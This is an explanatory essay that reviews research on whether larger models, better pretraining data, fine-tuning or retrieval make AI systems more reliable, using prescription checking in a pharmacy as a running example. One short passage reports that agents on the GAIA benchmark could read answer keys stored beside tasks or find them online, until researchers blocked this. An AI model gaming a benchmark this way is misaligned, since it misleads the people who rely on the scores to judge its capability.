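The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a problem and therefore varies more from run to run. This is plausible, but the formula for outcome consistency explains part of the effect more simply. An agent that fails nearly every task scores high because its results rarely change between runs. The least accurate agent in the tracker completed 17% of its tasks and scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14 agents. The agent with the lowest score, 0.55, completed half of its tasks.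 As a weak model improves, it first begins to succeed occasionally at tasks it always failed, so its consistency falls before it rises again.

The settings may also have favoured smaller models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not allow this, so they ran on their default settings. None of the six models they class as reasoning models is in the fast and cheap group, so some of the larger models' inconsistency may come from randomness that the smaller ones didn't have.

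### How far the result depends on the test

The airline benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. The main results use the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all agents and predictability for nearly all. Predictability rose because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Poor test data can therefore make a model look less reliable than it is, and a pharmacy that scores a model against past directions would face the same problem.

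With five runs of each of the 26 tasks, each agent had only 130 ordinary runs on this benchmark. An agent that failed once in a hundred runs would have a 27% chance of passing all of them. The test can therefore distinguish poor agents from fairly good ones, but it can't show whether an agent is good enough for a pharmacy.

On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could read the correct answers in a file stored next to the task or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. They blocked both methods before producing the final results.

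They used only one harness for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results. The finding therefore concerns the effect of changing the model while leaving the rest of the system alone.

The overall score weights its three parts equally. Between the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate, consistency and robustness each rose by about 0.05 and predictability by 0.25. The choice of weights therefore has a large effect on how much capability seems to improve reliability. A builder who needs trustworthy confidence scores would conclude that capability helps a lot, but hardly at all if they cared mainly about consistent behaviour.

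Part of the gain in predictability also comes simply from higher accuracy. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, here 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a score equal to its accuracy. If it completes more tasks, its "predictability" rises even though its confidence still can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

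The raw gains also make the gap between accuracy and reliability look too large, because overall reliability starts at 0.73 and can rise by at most 0.27, while accuracy starts at 33%. It is fairer to compare how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. From the least to the most accurate group, the shortfall shrank by about 66% for accuracy and 44% for reliability. Reliability still improved less, but the difference is smaller than the raw gains of 44 percentage points and 0.12 suggest. Across the 15 agents, accuracy and reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 (calculated from the tracker's rounded figures). More capable models do tend to be more reliable by this score, though their reliability improves more slowly than their accuracy.

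### Newer models are not simply larger

These results may not show the effect of scale, because a newer model can be smaller than an older one. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI used GPT-4o's speed and price to estimate that it was probably about an eighth of the size of GPT-4. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than the older GPT-4.5.

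In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways to train a model with the same computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

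Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the change. After pretraining, a model attempts tasks, and training rewards the attempts that turn out well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. They had roughly the same loss after pretraining, meaning they predicted text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's figures, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

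Reasoning models were also generally more reliable in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, but again reliability improved less than accuracy. Reasoning models were not significantly more consistent than other models on the airline tasks, nor significantly more predictable on GAIA.

Better training methods are not one of the three factors that a builder can trade against each other. They move the whole curve of equal failure, so that a given failure rate requires less scale. Comparing the 15 models therefore shows what a customer gets by switching to a newer or more expensive product, but it can't show the effect of increasing scale alone. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that control for size, training data and harness.

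Narrower tests provide some evidence on size itself. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of changing values and had to report the latest value of each item. A model's size predicted how well it did, but the length of text it could take in did not. A pharmacy model faces a similar task when a prescriber revises a dose several times in the same record. Rewording was still a problem even for a very capable model. Kutomanov also cites a test by Dong and colleagues that gave credit only if a model managed every variant of a task, and the score of the most robust model, GPT-5, dropped by 18.3%.

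Zhou and colleagues had already claimed that larger models can be less reliable (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024), but their claim was about models that developers have long since replaced.

### When accuracy approaches 100%

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. Other tests suggest that failures have become rarer since then. The consultancy Signal65 tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September and reported that it made 42% fewer weighted errors than Claude Opus 5 and completed 276 of 280 agentic tests. An error count is closer to a measure of accuracy than of consistency or predictability, so it doesn't show whether the newer model's failures are easier to manage.

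In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that enough capability would make separate measures of reliability redundant, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until models reach perfect accuracy, two that are equally accurate can fail in very different ways.

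The reply works better for benchmarks than for a pharmacy, because prescriptions don't get harder when models improve. Accuracy on a fixed task can approach 100%, and consistency must be high well before accuracy gets there. The average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average, so outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², where a is the agent's accuracy over all runs. This minimum is 0.36 at an accuracy of 80%, 0.92 at 98% and 0.996 at 99.9%. On a task where models are already that accurate, measuring outcome consistency separately adds little.

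High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's remaining errors are minor or that its confidence separates them from its correct answers. Suppose a model gets 9,990 of 10,000 prescriptions right. The ten errors could all be trivial or all be dangerous. The model might have low confidence in all ten, so that a technician who checks the least confident answers first sees them early, or it might be as confident in them as in the rest.

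## Can better pretraining data make up for a smaller model?

Researchers who pretrain their own models can change size and data separately, which customers comparing commercial models cannot do. They fit formulas called scaling laws to the results of many small training runs and use them to predict how well a larger run will do.

The best-known scaling law is the Chinchilla law. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They concluded that as the computation available for training grows, developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the older Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text. The two models took the same computation to train,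 and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. More text made up for the fourfold difference in size, but only because Gopher was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The law has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The loss L is the average of −ln p over text the model was not trained on, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains E as the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and the third is the loss added when it is trained on too little text.

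### What damaged text is worth

The Chinchilla law counts tokens but ignores what they contain. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality score Q, which is 1 for clean text and approaches 0 as the text gets worse:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

The experiments measured γ by deliberately damaging clean text. They used samples of 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. In up to half of the documents, half of the tokens were replaced with random ones. Q is the share of documents left intact. Seven levels of damage and three random samples of each size gave 63 training runs. Another 63 runs tested translation from English to German, with blanks instead of random tokens.

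Damage mattered less when there was more text. Damaging half of the documents raised the loss from 4.40 to 4.70 with 100 million tokens, but only from 3.58 to 3.67 with 10 billion. The fitted exponent γ was about 0.40 for web text and 0.17 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from these low values that the useful amount of data falls more slowly than its quality.

Damaged web documents apparently taught the model next to nothing, but they did no harm beyond taking the place of clean ones. The denominator D^β Q^γ, where D is the amount of data and Q is its quality, equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so the useful amount of data is D × Q^(γ/β). For web text, γ/β is 1.01, so a dataset with half of its documents damaged is worth about half as much as a clean one of the same size. For translation, γ/β is 0.69, and the half-damaged dataset is worth 62% of a clean one. A γ below one means only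 that the loss rises slowly as quality falls, and for web text it would rise about as slowly if someone deleted clean documents instead.

The experiments used one model size for each task, so the researchers did not test the paper's claim that better data allows a much smaller model. The claim comes from a formula they assumed.

### The limit for a small model

Better data leaves the size term A/N^α unchanged, so cleaning could lower the loss by no more than unlimited clean text would. We can calculate this limit using the constants in the Chinchilla law.

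The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong, mainly because their fitting software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a chart and fitted the law again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this formula to five cases.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
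|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.357 | 0.075 | 2.250 |
| 1 billion | Unlimited | 0.357 | 0 | 2.174 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.173 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

With unlimited text, the 1-billion-parameter model would match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the corrected law recommends. More data could therefore make up for a sevenfold difference in size, but no amount would let the small model match the 70-billion-parameter model. That would take about 11 billion parameters, even with unlimited text.

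These figures are rough. With the original constants, 4 billion parameters would be enough instead of 11 billion. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. For each set, they found formulas that fit the existing runs equally well but gave very different predictions for runs 300 times larger. The formulas' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The limit exists whatever the constants are, because it follows from adding the terms together, but the constants determine how low it is.

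The limit also applies to one kind of text at a time, because Q describes damage to a given kind of text. A developer who replaces web pages with textbooks or pharmacy directions changes what the model has to learn, which can also change A, α and E. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which higher-quality data shifted the best balance towards larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. Even the details of preparing the text matter. Lovelace and colleagues found that the Chinchilla constants explained only 71% of the variation in another team's runs on the same web corpus, compared with 99% after refitting. Pharmacy directions are short and repetitive, so a small model that only had to predict them might have a much lower limit than the table suggests.

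### Filtering the web

Developers improve pretraining data mostly by filtering. They start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard what looks useless. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, let researchers compare filters on the same pool of 240 trillion tokens. Its own filter, DCLM-Baseline, removed about 99% of the original archive and for a time represented the accepted view that strict filtering is worthwhile.

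In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering pretraining data still helps when computation is unlimited. They drew 670 million tokens at random from the DataComp-LM pool and made five filtered versions.

| Filter | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
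| Repetition | Pages that repeat many lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier rates as unlikely to be English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, and more by similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | All of the above, duplicates, and pages that a classifier rates as low quality | 2.1% |

The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters and varied how many times each model went through its data. They scored the models on cleaner text than the pool, including educational web pages. At 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool worked less well than using any of the four milder filters, and the gap showed no sign of closing. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered pool gave better results than all five filters after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The discarded pages had helped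 the models predict even educational text. DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens, very little for a large model, so the researchers also tested it with 100 million, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results.

They then added junk to the pool, some of it made-up words in random order and some of it additional web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the random words did little damage, and the shuffled pages eventually made the model better, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. That version was still improving when training ended. A shuffled page about France still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to occur together.

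Filtering works better than using the whole pool when computation is scarce, because each training step teaches the model more. A developer with enough computation to process 14 million tokens can go through the most strictly filtered text once or through about a fiftieth of the pool. With enough for 1.4 billion tokens, the developer would have to go through the filtered text 100 times but the pool only twice. Lovelace and colleagues found that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, and that larger models suffer more from it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports the same effect with milder selections. Training on the best 1% of a corpus gave better results at first, but after 30 billion tokens the next 9% gave a lower loss (2.33) than the best 1% (2.80).

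Model size also matters because a small model that has to learn junk has less room for everything else, while a large one can store both. Mohri and colleagues prove this for a very simple linear model. Its error includes a term for each pattern it has no room for, and these terms disappear once it has room for them all.

The model size at which filtering stops helping grows with the pool, so it is not fixed at 330 million parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass over the 670 million tokens, after three passes over 2 billion and after ten over 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never overtook it with the largest of these pools. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest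 training runs. One of their two methods assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which implies a model of about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes over the pool.

This is a long extrapolation from a pool 24,000 times smaller. Duplicates add to the uncertainty, since a small random sample contains few of them and the full archive contains many. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates shrank 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl to 3.7 trillion. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their general conclusion, and they still recommend filtering when computation is limited, as it is for every model a pharmacy could run today. Filtering substitutes for scale in this setting, because it helps small models most and a large enough model does better without it.

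### Small models that learned from textbooks

Some developers went beyond filtering and generated new training text. Microsoft's phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model released in 2023, was trained on selected code and on synthetic textbooks and exercises. A larger model, GPT-3.5, wrote the textbooks. Phi-1 solved about half of the problems in a standard programming test, more than many far larger models did.

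Small models have improved greatly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimates that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, and attributes this to a combination of better data, algorithms and architecture.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that better pretraining data can make up for a smaller model in reasoning but not in factual knowledge. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year someone founded a particular museum, and sorted them from well known to obscure. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, but scores on a test of difficult science questions rose by about two percentage points a month at a given size. Li argues that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store an arbitrary fact outright,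 and earlier experiments put its capacity at two to four bits per parameter.

The study compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of better data from that of other improvements. Still, it suggests that better data could teach a small model some of the skills a pharmacy needs, such as finding the frequency in a written direction. Better data may help less with facts, such as that patients take methotrexate weekly for arthritis, because a small model can store fewer facts than a large one.

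### Average loss and rare mistakes

A low loss doesn't show that a model rarely makes serious mistakes, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a million is the frequency of a drug with an unusual schedule. A model that gives the right word there a probability of 1% instead of 99% has a loss higher by

ln(0.99/0.01) / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000046

The model would nearly always get this drug wrong, but its loss would be the same to four decimal places. The loss gap between the 1-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models in the table above is about 40,000 times larger than the effect of this error.

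Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured factual errors directly. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references were real, correct and relevant. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two coefficients determines how much more data a smaller model needs to match a larger one. A model half the size needs about nine times as many works on a topic to do equally well, and a model a tenth of the size needs about 1,600 times as many.

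This rate probably understates the effect of data. More works on a topic also bring more facts to learn, so teaching a model one important fact through repetition may take much less additional data. The study is correlational, and S is only a proxy for the contents of the models' training data. Training clearly makes some difference, since models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality. Smith and colleagues call for controlled experiments that vary how often a fact appears in pretraining while holding model size constant.

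Scores differed widely between topics, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. According to the formula, reaching 0.90 on the dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the model has.

A fact can also be rare even when its subject is famous. In Li's tests, models could name 73% of the most prominent places and institutions but knew the founding or opening year of only 47%, because many texts that mention a bridge, for example, leave out when it opened. Methotrexate may be similar, since a text can mention the drug many times without giving its weekly dosing schedule.

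OpenAI's work on hallucination shows that a model can make factual errors even if every false statement is removed from its pretraining text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, unless it declines to answer. Such facts follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. A developer can repeat them in the training text, but first has to know which ones matter.

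False statements in the pretraining data are another source of errors, and the one that filtering can help with most. *HALoGEN* (2025) traces models' false statements back to the pretraining text and classifies them by whether that text contained the correct fact, contained a claim that was wrong or misleading out of context, or contained neither. Better filtering can remove incorrect text, but it can't add a missing fact or make a model recall one it has seen.

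Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate junk but not a consistent falsehood, such as many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France. To see how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported or contradicted the right answer. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported it and 0.23 contradicted it, so about 8% of those documents were wrong.

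They also give a simple model of when a filter helps, in which the probability of an answer equals its share among similar training examples. If 8% of the examples are wrong, a language model of any size is wrong 8% of the time. A filter that keeps 2% of the correct examples and none of the wrong ones removes these errors. If it also keeps 4% of the wrong ones, the error rate rises to about 15%. None of the five web filters checks whether a statement is true. A pharmacy's approved directions could provide such a check, though a pharmacy would normally use them to fine-tune an existing model, not to pretrain a new one.

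## Should domain knowledge come from a larger model, fine-tuning or retrieved text?

A pharmacy that uses someone else's model cannot redo the pretraining, but it can choose where the system gets its knowledge of medicines. Suppose a prescription for paracetamol reads "two 500 mg tablets every four hours". That is 6 grams a day, and the usual adult maximum is 4 grams. The multiplication is easy, so catching the error depends mostly on having the maximum to compare with.

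A larger model may have learned the maximum dose in pretraining, at least for a common drug such as paracetamol. Fine-tuning can teach an existing model the maximum through examples, such as prescriptions paired with a pharmacist's decision. A related method, continued pretraining, extends the next-word training to medical text. Either way, the model will keep using the old maximum after a regulator lowers it, and a model trained only on adults' prescriptions may apply the adult maximum to a child. Retrieval puts the maximum in the prompt, so the pharmacy can update it by editing a catalogue. Retrieval fails if the software fetches the wrong entry, if the entry doesn't give the maximum, or if the model doesn't use it.

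### Safety limits are harder to recall than uses

The closest evidence on maximum doses is about another safety limit, contraindications, which are the conditions in which a patient must not take a drug. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared models' accuracy on drugs' contraindications with their accuracy on drugs' uses. Each question named a drug and offered five diseases. From 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, accuracy in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 32% to 50% on uses, but only from 22% to 27% on contraindications, where guessing would give 20%.

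One likely reason is that general texts mention contraindications less often than uses. Wikipedia articles named 20% of the sampled uses and 10% of the contraindications, while official American drug labels named both about equally often (24% and 23%). This can't be the whole explanation, because the 14-billion-parameter model scored only 40% on contraindications that Wikipedia names, compared with 84% on uses that it names. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists.

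A harder version of the test used similar diseases as wrong answers and let the models say they didn't have enough information. Two of the Qwen2.5 models did as follows on contraindications.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 28% | 71% | Under 1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 25% | 24% | 51% |

The larger model got no more answers right, but it gave only a third as many wrong ones. A pharmacy would value having fewer wrong answers, even though the model answers fewer questions. Larger models don't automatically make fewer errors, since OLMo-2, another 7-billion-parameter model, still answered 64% of the questions wrongly.

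The researchers then added a passage from Wikipedia or research abstracts to the prompt. Averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy on contraindications rose by 14.2 points when the passage named the condition, and fell by 8.9 points when it mentioned neither the condition nor a broader group of diseases. If a share s of passages name the condition and the rest don't mention it, the change in accuracy is

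14.2s − 8.9(1 − s)

which is positive only when s is above about 39%. But accuracy is a poor guide here too. With an unhelpful passage the models declined 32.9 points more often, so their wrong answers must have fallen by about 24 points. Retrieval that finds nothing useful can still make a system safer if the model responds by declining.

Passages from the official drug labels raised accuracy by a further 15.8 points on the 135 contraindication questions where the label mentioned the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points on the other 211, for an average gain of about 3 points. The full label mentioned 23% of the sampled contraindications, while its "Contraindications" section mentioned under 3%. Most of those the label mentioned were under other headings, such as warnings, so software that retrieved only the "Contraindications" section would miss them.

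### Two experiments that seem to disagree

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared medical training with retrieval in two 4-billion-parameter models, the general model Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with further medical training. Both answered 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with and without retrieved text.

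*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and MedGemma on a different task. The models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They worked either from its title and their own knowledge or with the abstracts of those earlier studies. Three language models scored the models' conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones.

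| | Gemma | MedGemma | Advantage of MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no retrieval | 46.4% | 53.3% | 6.8 points |
| Exam questions, retrieved text | 47.3% | 51.4% | 4.1 points |
| Meta-analyses, title only | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.40 |
| Meta-analyses, source abstracts | 2.58 | 2.72 | 0.14 |

Medical training clearly improved exam performance, while retrieval had no significant effect on either model. On the meta-analyses, providing the source abstracts helped both models far more than medical training did, and with the abstracts MedGemma's advantage was no longer significant.

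The main difference is what the models received. Ha and colleagues kept only meta-analyses whose conclusions another language model judged could be inferred from the abstracts, so the text was sufficient by design. Buskila retrieved explanations written for the questions of a different medical exam, which might not contain anything useful. The exam questions also tend to describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step, so even a relevant passage may not settle the answer. Buskila adds that a 4-billion-parameter model may struggle to read three passages while solving the problem. That can't be the whole reason, because an 8-billion-parameter model in the meta-analysis study also improved with the abstracts, from 2.27 to 2.72.

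Retrieval corrected 156 of Gemma's exam answers and made 145 correct ones wrong, counts compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −2 to +3.5 points. Medical training also had more mixed effects than its average gain suggests. MedGemma got 231 questions right that Gemma had missed, but missed 144 that Gemma had got right. A pharmacy that switches to a specialised model should therefore retest the cases that already worked.

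Better text might have changed the result. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval from medical textbooks significantly improved results on the same exam. It also reports that medically specialised models made better use of the passages, which would make medical training and retrieval complements. In Buskila's figures, medical training helped less once the prompt contained retrieved text, which suggests the opposite, but the difference is too small to be sure of.

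When the system in the meta-analysis study had to search 25,000 abstracts, MedGemma's advantage was 0.31 with five documents per search and 0.15 with ten. These figures are noisy, but they suggest that good source text makes up for a lack of medical training better than an ordinary search does. A pharmacy can often skip the search and look up a drug's entry by its exact name.

### Ignored passages and false ones

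Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five general models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. Retrieval usually changed the results by only a point or two, and on multiple-choice questions it often lowered the smaller models' scores. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of search method or text collection.

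Nourbakhsh and colleagues also picked 100 research questions for which a language model judged that every search method had found sufficient evidence. With passages from a keyword search, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 41% to 66%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 41% to 58%. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, each did slightly worse with the passages than without them. Scale and retrieval therefore look like complements in the Llama family, but a large model may not use the evidence it is given. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the larger Llama model dropped to 26%, well below the 41% it scored without retrieval.

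A model can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in the source abstracts, all seven models they tested wrote coherent but false conclusions. Scores fell to about 1, lower than when the models had only the title. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of them, scored 2.90 without sources and 1.01 with false ones, so its own knowledge gave little protection. If a pharmacy's catalogue gives the maximum dose of paracetamol as 40 grams, a more capable model may well accept it, so the pharmacy needs to check the catalogue itself.

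Gemini scored 3.16 with the correct abstracts. Without them it scored 2.90, still slightly above the 2.72 that the 8-billion-parameter model scored with them. On this task, the more capable model therefore made up for missing sources, though it did best when it had them.

### Continued pretraining closes part of the gap

In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical training could bring a 7-billion-parameter model up to the level of a general model with 24 billion. They filtered 5.1 billion words of German medical text out of a web collection and trained three models further on it. The extra training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the researchers merged each model's parameters with those of its original version.

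The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's scores before and after this treatment. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of the gap to the larger model the treatment closed.

| German-language test | Before | After | General 24-billion model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 54.1% | 65.2% | 66.7% | 88% |
| Clinical knowledge | 69.1% | 75.9% | 78.9% | 69% |
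| College medicine | 63.0% | 65.9% | 73.4% | 28% |
| Medical exam | 50.2% | 54.2% | 68.8% | 22% |

On average, further training closed about half of the gap between the small model and the large one. The scores have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, so the individual percentages are rough, but their ordering makes sense because anatomy questions mostly test facts, which further training can supply, whereas exam questions often require a decision about a patient. When a language model judged longer answers side by side, the small model's win rate against the large one rose from 9% to 31%.

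The same treatment raised the 24-billion-parameter model's average test score by 3 points, but the original version won more often in the side-by-side comparison. Doll and colleagues suspect that the merging method works less well on large models.

Adaptation also had side effects in the small models. The adapted Mistral model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12, although the Qwen model did not have this problem. Both models became more long-winded. They also showed less overconfidence and contradicted themselves less often, according to the language model that classified the faults.

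A second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), followed eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through training and compared each with the next larger general model. On a preference score where 0.5 means equal quality, a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.07 to 0.16 against a 7-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.26 to a nearly equal 0.46 against one with 14 billion. Larger adapted models generally came closer to the next model up, but the comparison somewhat favours them, because that model was about three times as large for the smallest models and only about twice as large for the biggest. Training also did not help reliably, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended slightly below its original version in the judge's preferences.

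Models also seem to pick up medical style before medical knowledge. Preference scores typically reached 90% of their eventual gain after 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. With so few models, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. A further test, scored against criteria written by physicians, supports the same pattern, since only two of the eight models finished above their original versions. A builder who stops training when the answers start to sound professional could end up with a model that is more persuasive but hardly more accurate. Where factual precision matters most, Doll and colleagues recommend adding retrieval from curated medical sources.

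### A medical model that saw jargon everywhere

Fine-tuning on medical data can make a model worse at medical language. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical data. The general model chose the right definition of a term from a patient's notes 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a small difference with overlapping confidence intervals. On deciding whether a word was jargon at all, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, with 50% expected from guessing.

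On the second task, the medical model got 368 cases wrong that the general model got right. In 367 of these, it misclassified an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also more overconfident than the general model on both tasks.

Keng and Sun's result seems to contradict the drop in overconfidence in the German models. But the two studies used different training methods and measured different things. One compared stated probabilities with results, and the other had a language model label faults in written answers. Keng and Sun also caution that UltraMedical's training data and procedure may be responsible, so their result isn't evidence against medical fine-tuning in general. It does show that a model described as medical still needs to be tested on the task at hand.

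### Small models in narrow classification

Fine-tuning on the exact task is different. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) had models classify Reddit posts as anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. The table gives the F1 scores for anxiety on the original posts and on the same posts with the names of the conditions deleted.

| | Original posts | Names deleted |
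|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.781 | 0.632 |
| BERT, 110 million parameters, fine-tuned | 0.824 | 0.694 |
| MentalBERT, 110 million parameters, fine-tuned | 0.831 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no task training | 0.806 | 0.720 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no task training | 0.846 | Not tested |

MentalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on text about mental health, came within 1.5 points of the best general model. Most of its performance came from training on the labelled posts, since ordinary BERT was only 0.7 points behind it and did slightly better across all four categories. The fine-tuned Qwen model narrowly beat one general model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but lost to another, Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna failed to return a valid category for 15% of the posts, and these counted as errors. Better application design, such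 as restricting its output to the four categories, might have changed its ranking.

The small models do less well in the second column. About 69% of the anxiety posts contain "anxiety" or a related word, and the fine-tuned Qwen model relied on such words most heavily, losing 25 points without them. GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 9 and overtook every fine-tuned model. Huynh and Pham suggest that fine-tuning taught Qwen to rely on these words, though the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The labels are part of the problem, because they record which forum a post came from, not a clinician's judgement.

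Similarly, a pharmacy extractor may do badly on "each morning" if nearly all its training examples of daily medicines contain the word "daily". A test set drawn from the same source as the training examples, as MEDIC's was, would not reveal this weakness.

### Extraction, facts and judgement

For narrow extraction or classification, a small fine-tuned model is usually the sensible first choice, because the answer is largely in the input and examples can teach the model how to mark it. Thousands of training pairs similarly helped T5 at Amazon. Fine-tuning works here only if the labels are right and the examples cover how people actually write. A large general model is most useful for unusual wording that the examples missed.

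A drug's maximum dose is usually not in the prescription and can change, so it should be kept in a maintained catalogue. Retrieval is the better option when the system can identify the right entry and the entry gives the limit. Fine-tuning may teach a model to use such entries well, but limits stored in its parameters are harder to check and update.

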